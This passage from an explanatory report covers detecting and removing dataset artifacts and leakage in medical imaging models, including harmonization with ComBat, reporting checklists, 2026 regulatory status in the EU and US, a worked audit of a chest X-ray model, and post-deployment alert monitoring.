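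*LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) builds on this work with an extension for a popular code editor that also suggests corrections. Neither program can detect that a scanner or a patient number predicts the diagnosis, because that information is in the data, not the code. Yang and colleagues also exclude splits that ignore links between records, such as images from the same patient.

### Choosing a test

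The best test depends on the suspected artifact and on whether anyone has recorded it:

| Suspected problem | Suitable test | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Image size, record order, sub-collection or other file properties | Content-free control | Signals that nobody thought to include |
| Borders, background or objects away from the disease | Masking | Shortcuts inside the relevant region |
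| Scanner, department, age or other recorded variables | Matched test set | Variables that nobody recorded |
| Markers, text, compression or anything else that researchers can edit | Change the artifact alone | The same information elsewhere in the image |
| Evidence that a text model may be ignoring | Shuffle the evidence | Whether the model understands the evidence |
| Traces of a hospital or scanner in an embedding | Probe, then an edit or a matched test to check reliance | Traces too weak or complex for the probe |
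| Unknown local artifacts | External validation | Shortcuts that also work at the new site |
| Unknown visible marks | Saliency maps, then an edit to confirm | Blur, noise and other traces without a location |
| Oversampling, imputation or input selection before the split | Static analysis of the code | Signals already in the data |

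## Removing artifacts and deciding whether to deploy

Image size reveals the diagnosis in the KAU-BCMD mammograms, so the obvious fix is to make all the images the same size. Toufah and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, as well as keeping only the small images, and then repeated their content-free controls. The classifier received only the four measures of texture and contrast for the resized images, and those measures plus the dimensions for the small images.

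| Repair | AUC, local copy | AUC, public copy |
|---|---|---|
| Resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Set the shorter side to 467 pixels, then resize to 224 × 224 | 0.930 | 0.853 |
| Keep only images below 0.5 megapixels | 1.000 | 0.980 |

All six values are far above the limit of 0.60. Even among the small images, the classes had no sizes in common, and only 100 of those images, from 28 patients, remained in the public copy.

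Resizing images to the same dimensions leaves traces of their original sizes. Each new pixel averages about 200 original pixels in a large normal mammogram, but only about five in a small suspicious one. Averaging n independent errors divides their typical size by √n, so random noise of 10 grey levels would shrink to 0.7 in the normal image and 4.3 in the suspicious one. Compression marks also shrink unequally, because JPEG works on blocks of eight by eight pixels. At the final size, a block is less than one pixel wide in an image that was originally 2,816 pixels wide, and almost four pixels wide in one that was 467. An intermediate size doesn't solve this, because the large images still lose more detail in reaching it.

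Toufah and colleagues also think that resampling cannot give the two classes the same processing history, but they did not test this explanation further. Some of the texture difference may come from the breasts themselves, but that probably isn't the main cause, since similar measures reached an AUC of only 0.581 in part D1 of the Chinese database, where all images are the same size. It would be better to return to the original scanner files, export both classes with the same program and settings, and rerun the controls.

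### Deleting fields and changing the model

Deleting a field is enough if the model has no other way to get the information. For example, a model that predicts deaths from the first 48 hours should not receive the total length of stay. But in KDD Cup 2008, the image features partly revealed the patient's group even without the patient number, and in the pneumonia contest, the deletion itself left a trace.

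Developers can try to make traces in pixels less useful through augmentation, which randomly changes the training images. Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet-1k with different sets of changes. Adding blur made the network noticeably less sensitive to compression and other processing, but had little effect on its sensitivity to which camera took the picture. Combining blur with random color changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced both sensitivities. The network's accuracy on unusual pictures also rose, from 34.5% to 37.7% on a set of artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches.

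These results come from pictures of everyday objects, which people can still recognize when blurred. A fine crack in a hip may disappear along with the scanner's texture, so a medical team would have to check that the signs needed for diagnosis remain visible.

Another method works on a finished encoder. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer f that transforms each embedding x into f(x), and trained it against a classifier h that tries to identify the image's compression setting. The training alternates between two steps:

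1. Hold f fixed and train h to identify the setting from f(x).
2. Hold h fixed and train f to make h as uncertain as possible. With four settings, for example, h should give each a probability of 25%. This step also keeps f(x) close to x, so that the embedding stays useful, and pushes apart images that share a setting.

The layer made a range of encoders less sensitive to compression, and they recognized objects as well as before or slightly better. It also made them less sensitive to traces that the training had not targeted, such as the type of camera, whereas earlier research on visible shortcuts had found that suppressing one shortcut strengthened others. On unusual pictures, the layer most helped the encoders that had been most sensitive, and it sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

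Stojnić and colleagues chose the compression settings themselves, but a hospital cannot assign scanners to patients as freely. If sicker patients get portable X-rays, scanner type is correlated with disease, and a layer that removes everything related to the scanner may also remove signs of the disease.

Removing low-level traces can also hurt performance on tasks that depend on them. Stojnić and colleagues used encoders to distinguish real from generated images. An encoder trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy across 19 test sets, and encoders trained on images whose compression was strongly linked to object class did noticeably better. This suggests that removing such traces from an encoder would make it worse at detecting generated images, though the comparison does not measure that loss directly.

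Replacing photographs with generated images does not remove the traces either. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on Stable Diffusion images that were all compressed with the same settings. A probe still identified a test image's compression setting 29.9% of the time. The researchers consider this comparable to the result for a network trained on photographs. The generator may have reproduced traces from its own training data.

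### Harmonizing measurements from different sites

Statistical harmonization adjusts the measurements before training to remove differences between sites. The most common method, ComBat, was developed for genetic data. For each measurement, such as the amount of grey matter in one part of the brain, it estimates how far a site's values lie above or below those of other sites and how widely they spread. It then shifts and rescales them to match. ComBat treats any difference between sites as unwanted unless researchers tell the program to preserve it.

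Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, tested ComBat where that assumption fails. They predicted healthy people's ages from brain scans in four collections, each covering a different range: 19 to 26, 27 to 40, 41 to 60, and 61 to 79. They then repeated the test with three collections that had similar ages. The table gives the average error in years:

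| Method | Different ages at each site | Similar ages at each site |
|---|---|---|
| No harmonization | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| ComBat without ages | 15.9 | 6.0 |
| ComBat with ages, fitted on all scans | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| ComBat with ages, fitted on training scans | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.1 | 6.3 |

When ComBat wasn't given the ages, it treated the differences between young and old brains as differences between sites and removed them. The model then predicted roughly the same age for everyone. Supplying the ages prevented this but caused leakage, because ComBat then needed each test person's correct age to adjust their scan, even if it had been fitted only on the training scans.

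PrettYharmonize, which Nieto and colleagues developed, avoids this leak. It adjusts each new scan several times, once for each possible answer, and a second model combines the resulting predictions. On simulated data that contained only site effects, it reduced balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, so it removed most of the false signal.

Its error of 4.1 years is still weak evidence that it predicted age from the brain. The standard deviation of age within the four collections was between 1.6 and 6.1 years. Guessing the average age of each scan's collection would have given an error of only about 3.5 years, and none of the methods clearly beat that. When ages were similar at every site, no form of harmonization made much difference.

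The same pattern appeared when the researchers predicted which sepsis patients would die. Running ComBat without the outcomes lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.57 when deaths and survivors came mostly from different hospitals. When every hospital had equal numbers of both, all the methods scored between 0.69 and 0.72. Most real collections lie between these two extremes.

ComBat also leaks information in a simpler way if researchers fit it on the whole dataset before splitting. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* demonstrates this with scans of 1,740 people from 36 sites, and provides a version of ComBat that is fitted only on the training data. *Early detection of Alzheimer’s disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning* fitted ComBat this way. This prevents the leak, but it cannot recover a disease signal that ComBat has removed.

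Researchers can separate differences between patients from differences between scanners by scanning the same volunteers or test objects at every site. Any difference between those scans must come from the equipment or procedure. This costs more, and corrections based on the scans can become outdated as the equipment changes.

### Changing the split or the collection

Keeping all of a site's records in either the training set or the test set, as Howard and colleagues did with tissue slides, gives a more realistic score but does not fix the model. It also requires sites that have patients from both classes.

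Collecting both classes through one pipeline addresses the cause of artifacts. In a medical dataset, for example, the same machines scan sick and healthy patients during the same months, and one program exports all the files in random order. Researchers can sometimes approximate this after collection by matching the classes. Grommelt and colleagues matched the compression and size of real and generated images, and their detectors became more accurate with less than a quarter of the training data. But matching discards records and covers only the differences researchers have noticed. Even with a shared pipeline, doctors will order different scanners for different patients, so some links between equipment and disease will remain.

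### Do checklists reduce leakage?

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a model info sheet with each scientific claim based on a model. Researchers answer 21 questions on the sheet, arguing that the test data stayed separate from the training data throughout, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the population the claim is about. A reviewer who reads that a team filled in missing values before splitting the data can spot the leak without running any code.

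*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a broader checklist for researchers, reviewers and journals. It has 32 items and is the consensus of 19 researchers from several fields, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. The checklist also addresses errors of interpretation, such as calling a model ready for clinical use without evidence that it works elsewhere.

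No study appears to have shown that such checklists reduce leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan applied their sheet to the four faulty civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every error. But they already knew the errors, and the original researchers might have answered its questions wrongly.

Medicine has more experience with reporting guidelines. TRIPOD, a 22-item guideline from 2015, covers models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* examined 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 and found that the median study met 38.7% of the items. *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* found that adherence was 43.9% in 2011–2015 and 46.7% in 2016–2020. A newer version, TRIPOD+AI, adds items for machine learning. Both reviews measured how completely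 researchers described their work, and a model can have leakage even when it is fully described.

AI Snake Oil calls its checklist "far from enough", but argues that reporting standards have improved research in other fields and that errors are too common to wait for a complete solution. Kapoor and Narayanan add that reviewers rarely have time to check code, and that a false statement on a checklist is easier to challenge than an omission. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may give false assurance.

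That is a good reason to use checklists, since they take little effort, but it does not show how much they help. A journal could find out by requiring a checklist for a random half of its submissions and having experts review the code from both halves.

### Legal requirements in late 2026

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems. Providers must have procedures covering the data's origin and preparation. They must also look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The duty to look for biases that affect health could cover a model that misses disease when a hospital changes scanners, though the article doesn't mention shortcuts or require any particular test.

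These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. A type of system on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

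The rules for medical devices may change before then. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 10. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to the part of Annex I where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. Detailed technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

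In the United States, manufacturers must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose guidance documents are recommendations, not binding rules. *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that in its guidance on the whole life of an AI device, the FDA expects developers to test the device on representative populations, address bias early and monitor performance after sale. That guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower of its two priority levels, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is again among the agency's topics for fiscal 2027.

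The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let the agency review a manufacturer's future changes to a model in advance. A manufacturer would not learn from such a plan that a hospital has replaced a scanner.

### A worked audit

Suppose three hospitals want a model that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that radiologists can read the urgent images first. They have 30,000 images, and 1,500 show a collapsed lung. The numbers in this example are invented.

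The team begins by writing down its claim: when an image reaches the archive, the model can detect a collapsed lung that nobody has treated. It then follows images of both classes through each hospital's pipeline and lists the traces:

| Trace | Origin | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | Export software | Content-free control |
| Patient number and record order | Archive | Content-free control |
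| Portable scanner | Doctors' judgment of how ill a patient is | Baseline score and matched test |
| Left-right markers and text | Technicians | Swap or erase them in test images |
| Chest tube | Treatment | Separate test without treated patients |
| Errors in the labels | Program that reads the reports | Radiologists relabel a sample |

Before training, the team sets its stop rules. If image size or record order predicts the label with an AUC of 0.60 or more, the team delays training until someone finds the cause. The finished model must reach 0.85 on every test.

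Image size scores 0.71 because one hospital had exported its collapsed-lung images in a smaller format for an earlier project. The team exports all the images again with one program, and the score falls to 0.52. Scanner type scores 0.66 because 62% of patients with a collapsed lung had a portable X-ray, compared with 30% of the others. The team cannot remove that difference, so it treats 0.66 as a baseline and plans a matched test.

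Next, the team removes duplicates, keeps each patient on one side of the split and fits all preprocessing on the training data. It trains on two hospitals and tests on the third, rotating until each hospital has been the test set. For the final test, the team chooses a fourth hospital that uses portable scanners for nearly everyone, so recognizing the scanner is little help there.

| Test | AUC |
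|---|---|
| New patients from the three hospitals | 0.94 |
| Each hospital held out in turn | 0.91 |
| Patients matched on scanner, department and age | 0.88 |
| Fourth hospital | 0.90 |
| Patients without a chest tube | 0.76 |

Swapping the markers barely changes the model's scores, but the model fails the last test in the table, so the team does not deploy it. Testing at the fourth hospital could not expose this weakness because doctors there also use chest tubes. The low score does not prove that the model relies on the tubes, since untreated collapses may be smaller and harder to see. Either way, the model does not do what the team claimed. The team could collect more images taken before treatment and train again.

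The number of cases also matters. If the last test includes 200 images of collapsed lungs and 200 other images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.81, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. A much smaller test could not establish this. Toufah and colleagues estimated that with about 15 suspicious breasts in a test set, they could have detected only AUC differences of roughly 0.15 or more.

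The same steps would have caught many of the documented failures, but each would have missed others:

| Step | Would probably have caught | Could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and prediction time | Billing codes in models of hospital deaths; antibiotic orders in the first Epic model | Marks that normalization added to the cancer microbiome data |
| Test file properties before training | Image sizes in KAU-BCMD; patient numbers in CMMD, if someone thought to include them | Scanner traces in the Mount Sinai X-rays |
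| Remove duplicates and split before preprocessing | Copied brain scans; oversampled premature births; filled-in civil-war data | The pneumonia model, which already had a sound patient split |
| Hold out whole hospitals | The pneumonia model; ancestry predictions from tissue slides | Chest tubes and other cues common to all hospitals |
| Match patients and edit artifacts | The hip-fracture model; markers on COVID-19 X-rays | Optic disc size in the glaucoma photographs |

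Zero-padding in MRI data could have gone undetected through every step because it makes the task easier without predicting a label. The team would have found it only if someone had checked for it while mapping the pipeline.

### Monitoring after deployment

If a later version passes, the team first runs it silently. The model scores new images as they arrive, but doctors cannot see the scores, so the scores cannot influence the diagnoses used to judge the model. The team also asks the radiology department to report every new scanner, software update and change in export settings. After each change, the team repeats the controls and tests the model on a fresh sample.

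Some changes will go unreported, so the team also counts each scanner's alerts. Suppose one scanner produces 500 images a week and the model normally flags 4% of them, or 20. If the images are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly count is √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off if the count fell below 7 or rose above 33. If the count jumps to 41 after a software update while other scanners stay normal, the team suspends alerts for that scanner and investigates.

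A slow drift is harder to notice. An increase from 20 to 24 alerts a week would rarely trigger the weekly alarm, but over 26 weeks it would add up to 624 alerts instead of 520, a difference of almost five standard deviations. The team should also check running totals for this reason.

Alert counts can also stay the same while the model becomes less accurate, if additional false alarms offset additional missed collapsed lungs. To detect this, radiologists need to read a random sample of images each month without seeing the model's scores. The sample must include images the model did not flag and enough collapsed lungs to measure how many it misses.
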